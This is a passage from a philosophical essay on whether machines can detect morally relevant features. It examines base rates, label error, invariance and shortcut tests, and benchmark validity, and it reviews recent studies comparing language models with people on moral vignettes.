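### Unwritable and unlearnable patterns

People in this dispute often conflate the claim that nobody can write a pattern down as rules with the claim that nobody can learn it. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited, and Guarini explains elsewhere that it has to be short enough to serve as a premise in practical reasoning. The pattern behind "horse" is probably not surveyable, but children and image classifiers learn it easily.

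Some patterns are hard to learn from examples even though they are easy to write down. Suppose each case has 50 yes-or-no features and should be flagged if an odd number of them are present. A network trained in the usual way would have great trouble finding this rule. Changing any one feature reverses the answer, so a close resemblance between two cases doesn't indicate that they have the same answer.

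The way examples are presented can also affect whether a network learns from them. Guarini reports that some of his networks did not learn at all when training gave them a verdict only at the end of each case, but learned successfully when he trained them on verdicts along the way. A network that cannot learn a pattern from final verdicts alone may therefore still learn it if the same cases are presented differently.

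### Whether a successful detector refutes shapelessness

Learned detectors look like a way to test premise 4. One might argue that a machine has no moral outlook, so if it can predict how people will use "cruel" in new cases, an outsider can too, and cruel acts do form a pattern.

But a machine can lack values of its own without being McDowell's outsider. A language model has learned from many passages in which people call acts cruel, explain why, offer excuses and reject them. An anthropologist would use the same material to work out what people care about, which McDowell's outsider doesn't know. Delphi, too, seems to have got much of its ability from training on text before it received any moral labels.

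A network trained from scratch on labels alone would be closer to the outsider, who can see which acts people call cruel. But each label records how an insider weighed the case, and an insider has usually also written the description. Guarini's network received phrases such as "out of revenge" and "the lives of many innocents are saved", in which someone has already picked out what matters and partly evaluated it.

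A fairer test would use recordings of people's movements and voices, labelled only as "cruel" or "not cruel". The detector might be trained on kicks and taunts, then tested on cases where someone isn't invited. Success would be evidence against premise 4. None of the detectors in the previous section comes close to this.

High average scores are also weaker evidence of a learnable pattern than they seem, because most cruel acts could be much alike even if cruelty is shapeless. A detector that had learned only the common kinds could be right more than nine times out of ten and still fail on the unusual cases that the shapelessness argument is about. Väyrynen also points out that competent users of a word can be wrong about what it applies to. A detector that predicts what people call cruel will therefore reproduce their mistakes.

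A detector's failure is not evidence for or against shapelessness, because its makers may have used too few examples or left out the part of the situation that mattered.

A detector only needs to learn the cases it will meet from the descriptions it will get, and shapelessness does not rule that out. Many morally relevant features also have a pattern that can be described in non-moral terms, such as "the resident cannot reach her call button". If shapelessness causes a problem here, it is in deciding which features to look for, because there may be no complete list of the things that can make an unreachable button matter on one night and not on another.

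### Patterns that people have missed

If machines can learn moral patterns that nobody can state, they might also discover new ones. In *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis*, Zgliczyński-Cuber (2025) conjectures that suitably designed systems, which he calls "ethical resonators", could find "moral meta-patterns" that people cannot see. These are high-level normative structures that appear across cultures, are internally coherent, stay stable over time and generate coherent judgements about new cases. He proposes a design but reports no experiment, and he acknowledges that the fully introspective systems he has in mind do not exist.

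He proposes several ways to tell a genuine moral pattern from a statistical accident. A genuine pattern should carry over from one area, such as medical ethics, to another, such as business ethics. It should also hold in borderline cases, predict moral judgements in new contexts, and be the simplest structure that explains those judgements. He also suggests asking experts to assess a proposed pattern without telling them whether it came from a person or a machine, and checking whether independent systems arrive at similar results.

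These tests work better for discoveries about people's judgements than for discoveries about right and wrong. A machine might find an unnoticed regularity in people's judgements, for example that care-home managers excuse the night staff more readily than the day staff for the same lapse. Prediction is a good test of that. But if the machine had found something about right and wrong that people generally get wrong, it would predict their current judgements badly in exactly those cases. Agreement between systems would not help much either if they had all learned from similar text, because they could share the same bias. Greene (2017) argues that good moral intuitions require both representative data and good training, and warns that in public moral controversies training may reinforce the differences between groups. Training a machine could also reinforce such differences.

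People who noticed moral patterns that others had missed have usually persuaded them with cases and reasons. Guarini's example of killing to escape a burden comes from Judith Thomson, who asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who would die if they disconnected themselves. Some readers who had thought abortion after rape impermissible changed their minds because they saw a similarity they had overlooked and could find no difference that justified treating the cases differently. A machine could supply a comparison like this for people to examine. But if it could only report that its internal units grouped the two cases together, people could not tell whether the grouping reflected a moral similarity or was an accident of its training.

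## What counts as reliable moral detection

People who want to know whether a detector has learned a moral pattern or an accident of its training will probably start by counting its mistakes. Suppose a company with many care homes runs 10,000 reports through a detector, and 1 per cent of them describe mistreatment. The detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, the same invented error rates as the earlier detector for unreachable call buttons.

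| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistreatment | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No mistreatment | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

As before, only about 15 per cent of the alarms are right. Yet the detector sorts 9,495 of the 10,000 reports correctly, so its makers could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 95 per cent. Overall accuracy is close to useless for judging a detector of something rare, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent while missing every victim.

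The share of alarms that are right depends on three numbers:

share right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here s is the share of bad reports that the detector catches, f is the share of harmless reports that it wrongly flags, and b is the *base rate*, the share of all reports that are bad. The makers can measure s and f in a trial, but b depends on where the company uses the detector. In homes already under investigation, b might be 10 per cent, and 67 per cent of alarms would then be correct. If only one report in a thousand were bad, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be correct. The formula also shows which improvements would help most. Catching every bad report would raise the share of correct alarms only from 15 to 17 per cent, whereas cutting f from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to about 65 per cent.

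Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what the company does with the flagged reports. A manager who rereads them will read 585 reports instead of 10,000 and find nine-tenths of the mistreatment. If the company instead suspends everyone named in a flagged report, it could suspend several hundred people who did nothing wrong.

### Why agreement with labels is not accuracy

Calculating these figures requires knowing which 100 reports contain mistreatment. Researchers usually have only labels, which people sometimes get wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, cite an average label error rate of 3.3 per cent in some of the most widely used AI datasets, and up to 98 per cent in certain classes. Those datasets include ImageNet, whose labels mostly name ordinary objects, and moral labels are unlikely to be more accurate.

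Researchers often try to remove mistakes by voting. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Word on Machine Ethics* how Delphi's makers had three crowdworkers assess whether each of its free-text answers was plausible, and took the majority view as the "gold label". If each worker were wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). Voting would not correct mistakes caused by a blind spot that all three workers shared.

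Suppose 10 out of 100 yes-or-no labels are wrong, and a detector agrees with 95 of the 100. If all five disagreements fall on wrong labels, the detector is right about those five cases and the 90 correctly labelled ones, which makes 95. If they all fall on correct labels, it is wrong about those five cases and the ten wrongly labelled ones, which leaves 85. So the detector may be right anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent of the time, and the agreement figure alone can't narrow this range.

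If labellers get ten of 100 labels wrong, a perfect detector would agree with only 90 of the labels. A detector that agrees with 95 must have reproduced at least five of the mistakes, so a higher score can mean a less accurate detector. The problem is worse when the feature is rare. If 100 of 10,000 reports describe mistreatment and labellers wrongly mark 1 per cent of the other 9,900, they add 99 false cases to the 100 real ones. About half the "mistreatment" labels are then wrong, even though about 99 per cent of all the labels are correct.

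Careful reviewers need to recheck a random sample of the cases where the detector and the labels agree, as well as the cases where they disagree. Rechecking the disagreements alone can only raise the detector's score or leave it unchanged, because it misses the mistakes that the detector and the labels share.

### Changing the case and changing the place

Even with perfect labels, a score reveals little about why a detector gives the outputs it does. To investigate this, a tester can run an *invariance test*, changing details that don't matter morally and checking that the output stays the same. The tester might give Mrs Tanner another surname, move her to room 9 or have her watch a quiz instead of the news. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which generates hundreds of altered cases, argues that a model whose responses shift substantially under such changes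 is sensitive to features it should ignore.

It can be unclear whether a change is irrelevant. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that when only the language of a story changed, nine models' answers flipped in between 12 and 28 per cent of cases drawn from an online forum about personal conflicts. Most of these flips probably count against the models, but translation can alter a shade of meaning, and a reader might reasonably assume that a story in Chinese is set where other customs apply. Some models also give different answers to the same question asked twice, so a tester should rerun the unaltered cases to see how often the answers flip without any change.

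A detector that always gives the same output passes every invariance test. Testers therefore also need pairs of cases that differ in one morally important fact, where the output ought to change. For example, the aide moves the call button to the windowsill, out of Mrs Tanner's reach, in one case and to the bed rail, within her reach, in the other. A program that never flags anything fails on every pair, and so does one that flags any mention of moving a call button. Both programs still classify half of the individual cases correctly, so testers should give credit for a pair only when the program gets both cases right.

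The same change to a case can test whether a detector's output stays the same or whether it changes, depending on what the detector is for. Adding that a button is broken should not affect a detector that signals whether the button is out of reach, but it should change the output of one that signals whether the aide did wrong. A developer can't tell whether a detector has passed without first deciding whether it is meant to identify a morally relevant feature or give a moral verdict.

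Pairs of cases that differ in one fact test only the facts that the testers thought of. Their wording can also give away the answer, since a detector might learn that the word "faulty" usually goes with innocence. Each pair shows a fact's effect in only one context, so if pleasure counts in favour of a harmless act but against a cruel one, testers would need at least two pairs to show this.

*Calibration* matters for detectors that output a probability. A detector is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the reports to which it gives 80 per cent contain the feature, and likewise for other values. A linear probe always outputs a number between 0 and 1, but its makers have to check whether that number works as a probability. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 reports contain mistreatment, a program that gave every report a 1 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration can also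 hide unfairness. Suppose a detector gives 50 per cent to 200 reports, and 100 of them contain mistreatment. It looks calibrated, but perhaps 80 of those 100 are among the 100 reports about residents with dementia, and only 20 are among the 100 about everyone else. The detector would then badly understate the danger to residents with dementia, who are the least able to complain.

Testers can also try a detector on people and places missing from its training data. Staff at another care home may write "bell" for "call button", or dictate their notes, and its residents may want different care. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that, with some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the moral principles of the demographic groups who had labelled its data. More labels from the same groups would not have revealed this. A lower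 score in a new place may mean that the detector is worse there, or that the new labellers have a different idea of neglect. Somebody has to read the disputed cases to find out which.

### Shortcuts, and tests that measure something else

A *shortcut* is a cue that goes along with a feature in the training examples but is not the feature itself. If most of the neglect in a training set happened at night, a detector could learn to respond to "lights out". It would still do well on held-out entries from the same homes, because the cue would be there too.

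The best-known moral example, now dated, comes from Albrecht and colleagues, who obtained a "superhuman" score from GPT-3 and then reworded some of the short everyday scenarios in the test. *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022) reports that the rewording could turn even GPT-3's most confident correct verdicts into wrong ones, though people judged the reworded scenarios to be practically the same. Rewording could just as easily turn wrong verdicts into right ones, which suggests that GPT-3 was responding largely to the choice of words.

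Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues report in *The state of LLM ethical decision-making* that GPT-4 mostly avoided this weakness and got most of the reworded scenarios right, though it answered that it was safe to poke someone one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is. The researchers could not tell whether the gain came from better reasoning or later training. Newer models may also have seen old test questions during training. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which carry this risk.

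People also made many mistakes on the same scenarios, often because they misread them. Such mistakes are easier to tolerate than a detector's reliance on a shortcut. If a tired manager misses one bad report in ten at random, and a colleague independently does the same, both miss only about one in a hundred. Two copies of the same detector miss the same reports, and anyone who knows its shortcut can write a report that gets past both.

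A tester can look for a shortcut by training a second program only on the suspected cue, much as Lauer and colleagues did with colours and objects. If that program scores nearly as well as the detector, the test gives no reason to think that the detector uses anything more. A tester can also replace the cue, as *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* did with the word "morally" in its prompts. The components it had located inside the models contributed about five times as much to moral judgements as randomly chosen ones did. They still did when "socially" replaced "morally", so they don't depend on that word. But they contributed about as much to other normative judgements as to moral ones, so calling them moral components would be misleading.

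A test of moral detection needs *construct validity*, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what its name claims. A test can lack it even when nobody has taken a shortcut. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi returns "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. A system trained and tested on such examples could score well by detecting what people advise against rather than what is immoral.

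Tests of moral reasoning have a similar gap when they highlight the relevant features in advance, a problem that *Discerning What Matters* describes. Snoswell and colleagues found it in almost all the studies they surveyed, and compare it to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1 per cent. The percentages are rhetorical, but the criticism is fair. For the care home, a better test would use a month of unedited logs, most of them uneventful, with no hint about where to look.

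### What to score a detector against

Of the 69 studies, 52 compared a model's judgements with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' opinions. LaCroix and Luccioni reject this approach, arguing that nobody can build a benchmark of how ethical a system is, because a benchmark needs correct answers and the available data don't contain them. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that collected opinions about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. A car that matched the answers would be doing what players on average said they wanted, but not necessarily acting ethically. They add that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, and that researchers who speak of correct answers assume moral realism.

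LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns do not exist. They reply that the pictures are real and that people broadly agree on what counts as a unicorn. Researchers could likewise measure how well a system matches some group's conventions, as long as they didn't call the result ethics.

Under this reply, the company can still test its detector against a written standard of care, provided that it names the standard and says who wrote it. The reply also doesn't apply to factual features, since whether Mrs Tanner could reach the button has a correct answer on any view of morality. And not every moral case is a dilemma. The remaining objection is to presenting a score as a measure of ethics in general. That objection seems right, even if some philosophers who reject realism would still allow that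 moral judgements can be correct.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark would be impossible even if realism were true, because the world contains more situations than any dataset can, and a rare one may do the most damage. But engineers test brakes and doctors evaluate blood tests despite the same problem. Rare situations limit what a good score can show, and that limit can be estimated. If a detector makes no serious mistakes in n independent test cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 3,000 reports, that is about one serious mistake in every thousand. This estimate assumes that the test cases resemble those the detector will face in use.

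Pooled opinions raise a different problem. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) contrast them with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. The ox's weight could be checked, but they argue that moral questions are not empirical in that way and that the average view often just reflects the status quo. They mention hostility towards Roma people, which is a majority view in parts of Europe. A model trained on opinions there could learn that hostility, and would match its labels better as a result.

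Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi resembles an opinion survey, and that nobody accuses the people who run surveys of endorsing the answers. They accept that it would take further arguments to show that everyone should abide by the dominant opinion, and they offer none. So the two sides agree that pooled opinion does not settle what is right. But Talat and colleagues insist that a system that issues moral judgements is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. They have a point about the wording, because a survey reports what share of respondents condemned an act, whereas Delphi returns "it's wrong", often about an act that no respondent considered. An output such as "most of our labellers would probably call this wrong" would be more accurate.

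Pooling worked for the ox because averaging cancels mistakes that point in different directions. It doesn't correct a mistake that most people share. For a label such as "out of reach", raters' mistakes mostly cancel out, and anyone can check by going into room 14. For "neglect", the raters may share a prejudice about what old people need. Their agreement is therefore not a measurement, but it is still some evidence, especially if they come from different backgrounds and have heard the residents' side.

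Snoswell and colleagues would give up on ground truth except in extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, they argue, and different ways of combining their judgements give different results. The combined judgements can even contradict each other. Suppose that three raters all think the aide wronged Mrs Tanner if, and only if, Mrs Tanner needed the button and the aide had no good reason to move it:

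| | She needed the button | No good reason to move it | The aide wronged her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A feature detector and a verdict detector could each match the majority labels perfectly, and their outputs would still be inconsistent with each other.

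Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a system is reasonable, meaning that it reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. This standard suits a case like room 14, where sensible people might disagree about whether the aide was negligent or merely careless, but would all reject the verdict that an old woman's calls don't matter.

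However, the proposal still needs a reference standard, because somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends. Where most people are hostile to Roma, a local panel might put that hostility inside the range. Consistency is not enough either, since a detector that ignored every complaint from residents with dementia would be treating similar cases alike. Calling a verdict a mistake, even a reasonable one, also assumes that some answers are wrong. The proposal's advantage is that people who could never agree on one correct verdict can often agree on which verdicts to rule out. A model's stated reasons would also help, but only if they actually produced its verdict, and none of the 69 studies checked this.

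### Using moral judgement to check a moral detector

All these tests rely on moral judgement. Someone has to decide which features are relevant (a working button, but not a surname), which labels are mistakes, and which verdicts are unacceptable. A sceptic could object that a detector tested in this way only reproduces people's judgements and so can't support them.

Early makers of thermometers faced a similar problem, which Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer converts the height of a liquid into a temperature, so its maker has to know how the liquid expands as it gets hotter. But nobody could find that out without already being able to measure temperature.

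People first judged temperature by touch. They came to place some trust in a tube of liquid that rose when things felt hotter, because its readings mostly matched what they felt. They then used the tube to correct their sense of touch. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but the liquid in the tube stands at the same level. Thermometer makers also needed fixed points, and considered melting butter and deep cellars before settling on freezing and boiling water. The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary too, and the steam above it was steadier. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another, a test that assumed as little theory as he could manage. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass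 disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. A theory that defined temperature independently of any particular substance came later.

So people can use a rough standard to build an instrument, then use the instrument to correct the standard. Something similar can happen with moral judgement. Suppose a manager labels several hundred log entries and trains a detector on them. It gives nearly the same score to two entries about unanswered calls, though she excused the night aide and blamed the day aide. She rereads both entries, finds no difference that would justify this, and changes one of her labels. She has corrected a judgement using a tool trained only on her own judgements. This circularity did no harm because she was checking one judgement against many others, and because she reread the two entries herself before deciding which label to change.

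The comparison with thermometers fails in several ways. Air and mercury expand through different physical processes, so their agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but detectors trained on similar text can share a bias, so Regnault's requirement that instruments agree is a weak test of them. Morality has something like fixed points, such as the wrongness of torturing someone for fun, but these are extreme cases and give little help with a call button left on a windowsill. We also have no agreed scale between the fixed points, and no accepted moral theory yet explains why the detectors work.

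Moral detectors can also change what they measure. Aides who learn what sets off the detector may start to write "tidied bedside area" to avoid triggering it. Managers who see its output every morning may come to judge cases the way it classifies them. The managers would then agree with the detector more often, even though neither had become better at identifying when a resident cannot call for help.

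## How language models compare with people at picking out morally relevant features

Before a manager lets a language model's list correct her own reading of a log, she should know whether she or the model misses more morally relevant features. Recent studies seem to disagree, but they tested different models on different tasks, so they could all be right. One found that several models did worse than ordinary people when the relevant details did not stand out. Another, from largely the same team, found that newer models list much the same features however much irrelevant detail surrounds them. A third found that an irrelevant story could make a small model choose badly even when the right answer was obvious.

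### How a vignette gives its answer away

Researchers mostly test moral reasoning with vignettes, short stories written for the purpose. In *Discerning What Matters*, Daniel Kilov and colleagues list five ways the writer of a vignette "pre-highlights" what matters. The writer keeps only the details that obviously count, and leaves out anything eye-catching but irrelevant, such as the weather or a brand name. The writer also uses words like "steal" and "lie", which signal what is at stake, and ends by presenting a dilemma and asking for a choice. Finally, readers ordinarily assume that every detail in a very short story is there for a reason.

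In one published vignette, Emma reviews technology for a large online following, and a company sends her a product that she finds poor and possibly harmful to users. Should she criticise it publicly, which might damage the company's reputation, or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company? Anyone asked to list the morally relevant features could do fairly well by copying them from the question. By contrast, the person who wrote the log entry for room 14 did not have a dilemma in mind, and mentioned the call button in one of several sentences about an ordinary evening.

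### Six models, lay people and philosophers

Kilov's team ran two experiments on six language models that were current in early 2025. They gave each model a vignette and asked it to name up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, give a reason for each, recommend an action, and list what other information would be useful. Lay people recruited online did the same tasks. Other people, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

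The team converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. It gives each competitor a strength, β, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The human answers had a strength of 0. GPT-4o had a strength of 0.33 at naming features in the published vignettes, so the formula gives it a 58 per cent chance of beating the human answer.

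The first experiment used 12 vignettes from earlier research. For the second, the team started with an unpublished collection of 351 stories and had GPT-4o edit some of them to remove morally loaded words. An independent moral philosopher then picked the best 12. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it would suit a rescue cat. The three children are thin and have holes in their clothes, and boxes and bags cover the floors. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw, but she tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The vignette also includes a passing train, recent rain and Ethan's height. It never uses the word "neglect", so the reader has to realise that the children matter more than the cat.

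The table gives each model's estimated chance of beating the human answer at naming relevant features. The entry is "no clear difference" where the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
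| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

On the new vignettes, Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features. But no model differed reliably from people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than people at spotting missing information. This fits the team's view that these models were weak at noticing morally relevant features, and that published tests don't reveal this weakness.

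The differences are modest, though, and the human answers were better than typical ones. The team collected four to six lay answers to each published vignette and entered only the one it judged best, partly on whether the person had identified substantive moral features, but it used each model's first answer. This makes the models' success on the published vignettes more impressive and their failure on the new ones less worrying, since a model could match the average person and still lose to the best of five. The second experiment recruited a new group of 22 lay people, so part of Claude's fall from 53 to 41 per cent may be due to better human answers.

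Professional philosophers also answered the new vignettes, and did no better than the lay people on any task. For each vignette, the team had chosen the best of three philosophers' answers, so selection favoured both groups. Perhaps training in moral philosophy does little to help people notice what matters in an everyday story. The assessors, who were not philosophers, may also have missed or disliked what the philosophers added. On a typical comparison, 72 or 73 per cent of assessors sided with the majority. If they had all chosen at random, the figure would still have been a little over 60 per cent, because chance usually produces a majority in a group of about ten.

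The new vignettes have less loaded wording and more irrelevant detail than the old ones, and no model can have seen them during training. The experiment cannot show which of these differences hurt the models. GPT-4o was one of the three models that did not fall behind, and it may have benefited from helping to edit the vignettes. Most of the new vignettes also end with a question such as "Should Priya tell her friend?", so they still highlight the moral problem to some extent.

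### Irrelevant stories before a moral question

Shaw and colleagues borrowed their idea from experiments in which smells and noise seemed to affect how people treat strangers. They collected 30 short stories, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant, and placed them before unrelated moral questions. In an unpleasant story, a drunk man at a railway station grabs "your" sleeve. In a neutral one, you brush out your hair after a party. The word "Later" introduces the moral question.

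One set of questions contained 687 clear cases, such as a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the team recorded how much probability it gave to the option that follows the relevant moral rule:

score = p(follows the rule) / (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule))

The average scores, in per cent, were as follows. The first three models are small, with about 3 or 4 billion weights.

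| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise Llama's result, a fall of more than 30 per cent (just under 30 percentage points). But a neutral story lowered Llama's score by about two-thirds as much, so most of the fall had nothing to do with unpleasantness. Any long, irrelevant opening may lower Llama's score. Qwen3's result fits the comparison with human moods better, because only the unpleasant stories lowered its score.

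The pattern was less consistent for longer cases. The team took 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Without a story, Qwen3 gave a probability of 49 per cent to the verdict that the poster alone was at fault, compared with 23 per cent after a pleasant story, 22 per cent after a neutral one and 12 per cent after an unpleasant one. The unpleasant stories made Qwen3 much more lenient towards the poster, although the team had generally expected them to make models more disapproving.

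GPT-4.1 was much steadier. Its average probabilities moved by less than three percentage points on the Reddit posts and by about one on the clear cases. It shifted more on 500 short questions from the Norm Bank, the dataset used to train Delphi, where the probability of "It's wrong" rose from 29 per cent without a story to between 32 and 35 per cent with one. The rise was largest after the neutral stories.

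Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to the stories. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect on the clear cases but did not remove it. Qwen3's written reasoning hints at the cause. After a story about an untidy roommate, it mentioned that "the user" might be in a bad mood and discussed what such a person would be likely to do.

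The question, "Which of the following would you do?", can reasonably be read as asking what the person in the story would do. A miserable morning may well affect whether someone helps an injured stranger, even though it has no bearing on whether he should. Some of the change on the clear cases could therefore come from models predicting that person's behaviour. This can't explain the results on the other two sets of questions, which asked about someone else's conduct.

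### A thousand cases with noise added

In July 2026, Kilov and several of the same colleagues published a more optimistic result. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* describes MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 vignettes, and uses it to test whether models list the same features with and without irrelevant noise.

In one vignette, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older relatives. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency, partly because it tends to leave the same women with the unpaid work. Her father says the ritual holds the family together. The noisy version adds that Anika is a nurse, that the chairs creak and that a spoon taps a glass in the kitchen. Other versions put one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, or an unrelated conversation with a chatbot, before the clean vignette. Two experts checked a sample of the added details and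 agreed almost completely that they were irrelevant.

Eight models, all released between February and April 2026, went through each version of each case three times, listing every relevant feature they could find. The team merged the three lists, removed duplicates, and used another program to turn each feature into a vector of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine between two vectors measured how alike the features were. For each feature on the noisy list, the team found the closest match on the clean list, then averaged the similarities of these matches. It did the same for each feature on the clean list, matching it against the noisy one.

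Each model averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated vignettes scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, which the team treats as a floor. The number of features changed reliably in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise, but the team thinks this was mostly because the models divided the same content more or less finely. The team also tested a very small model to check the measure. That model scored close to or below the floor under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least gross failures.

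The measure might not detect the loss of a single feature. Suppose a model lists six features for a clean case and misses one of them when noise is present. The other five have close matches, at 0.90 each, while the missing one has only an unrelated feature to match with, at 0.60. The average is (5 × 0.90 + 0.60) / 6 = 0.85. These figures are invented, but 0.85 is a typical score in the study. In the log from room 14, the missing feature could be the call button. The team acknowledges that the measure may be too coarse to detect some moral shifts.

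Models vary from one run to the next, so comparing two clean lists from the same model would have helped show how much of the difference came from the noise. If two clean runs scored 0.86, a noisy score of 0.85 would suggest that the noise had almost no effect, whereas if they scored 0.95, the noise would have lowered the score. Each model produced three clean lists for every case, but the team merged them before making any comparison and doesn't report how similar they were.

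The floor is also easy to exceed. It is the average score for 500 random pairs of vignettes about different moral concerns in different areas of life, so many unrelated pairs must score above it. The paper does not specify whether the floor used the same best-match rule as the main scores. If the floor compared whole answers, the rule could explain part of the gap between the average floor of 0.61 and 0.85, since picking the closest match for each feature raises the score even when two lists have little in common.

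The study tested only whether noise changes the models' answers. It did not compare the models with people, and it relied on earlier research for the claim that models do well on clean vignettes.

### Why the results conflict

The age and size of the models are an obvious explanation. *Discerning What Matters* appeared in a conference's proceedings in July 2026, by which time developers had replaced all six of the models it tested. Three of the four models in Shaw and colleagues' study are small enough to run on a good home computer, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, barely moved on two of the three sets of questions. The MORPH-1K models were much newer, and the team set them to reason at length before answering, which Shaw and colleagues had found to help. (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have released newer models since, so even these results are slightly out of date.)

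Size alone probably doesn't explain this. When Shaw and colleagues compared small models from the same family, the larger one was sometimes more sensitive to the stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest of the six models in the 2025 experiments, did worst on the new vignettes.

The studies also measured different things. Shaw and colleagues recorded choices and verdicts, whereas MORPH-1K records lists of features. A model could list the same features after a story about a drunk man at a station and still weigh them differently when it chose what to do. Its list would then pass the invariance test, but its verdict would fail. The two studies used the same 30 stories, so it would be easy to check this by asking one model for both a list and a verdict, but neither study did.

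The two studies of lists differ in a similar way. In the 2025 study, a model could name at most five features, so each irrelevant one took the place of something better. The MORPH-1K instructions were to list every relevant feature. A model that can't reliably tell what matters can then list everything plausible, and will usually include the important features. A long list may be acceptable to someone with time to read it all, but producing one is a different skill from picking out the five features that matter most.

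Wording may be the most important difference. The 2025 team had removed morally loaded language from its new vignettes, whereas the 2026 team selected for it, using a dictionary that scores more than 3,000 words for how strongly people associate them with concerns like care and loyalty. Claude Opus 4.6 grouped the high-scoring words into themes, and GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 vignettes around them. Both models were also among the eight tested. The team discarded 318 vignettes with too little moral vocabulary and preferred the highest-scoring of the rest, to get the clearest examples.

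The Patel vignette, for example, ends with the question of whether respecting established family structures "is an obligation in itself", or whether loyalty sometimes means changing them. A model can hardly miss that family duty and loyalty matter here. Noise such as the creaking chairs makes a vignette longer without removing its cues, so MORPH-1K mostly shows that recent models can ignore distractions around a clearly stated moral problem, whereas nobody states the problem in Ethan's story or in room 14.

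The 2026 models might still do very well on the 2025 vignettes, since a more capable model has a better chance of working out why thin children in torn clothes matter. Testing this would mean giving the eight newer models the 12 unhighlighted vignettes and comparing their answers with human answers that nobody had selected for quality.

### Expert criteria as a yardstick

Another approach is to ask experts in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 people with degrees or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each scenario's criteria. Each criterion covers one point, such as whether the answer considers a particular person's interests, and has a weight from −3 to +3. About 39 per cent of the criteria are about identifying relevant considerations, and the rest are about the quality of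 the reasoning and advice.

A language model, GPT-oss-120b, then judged which criteria each answer met. This is less circular than it sounds, because checking whether an essay mentions the patients is easier than realising unaided that the patients matter. The model scored about 76 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders, so it made a fair number of mistakes.

The 14 models met an average of 53 per cent of the criteria for identifying considerations. The paper's text gives about 46 to 48 per cent, which does not match its figures for each model. Scores ranged from 32 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69 per cent for a Qwen3 model, and GPT-5 got 56 per cent. In a scenario about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients.

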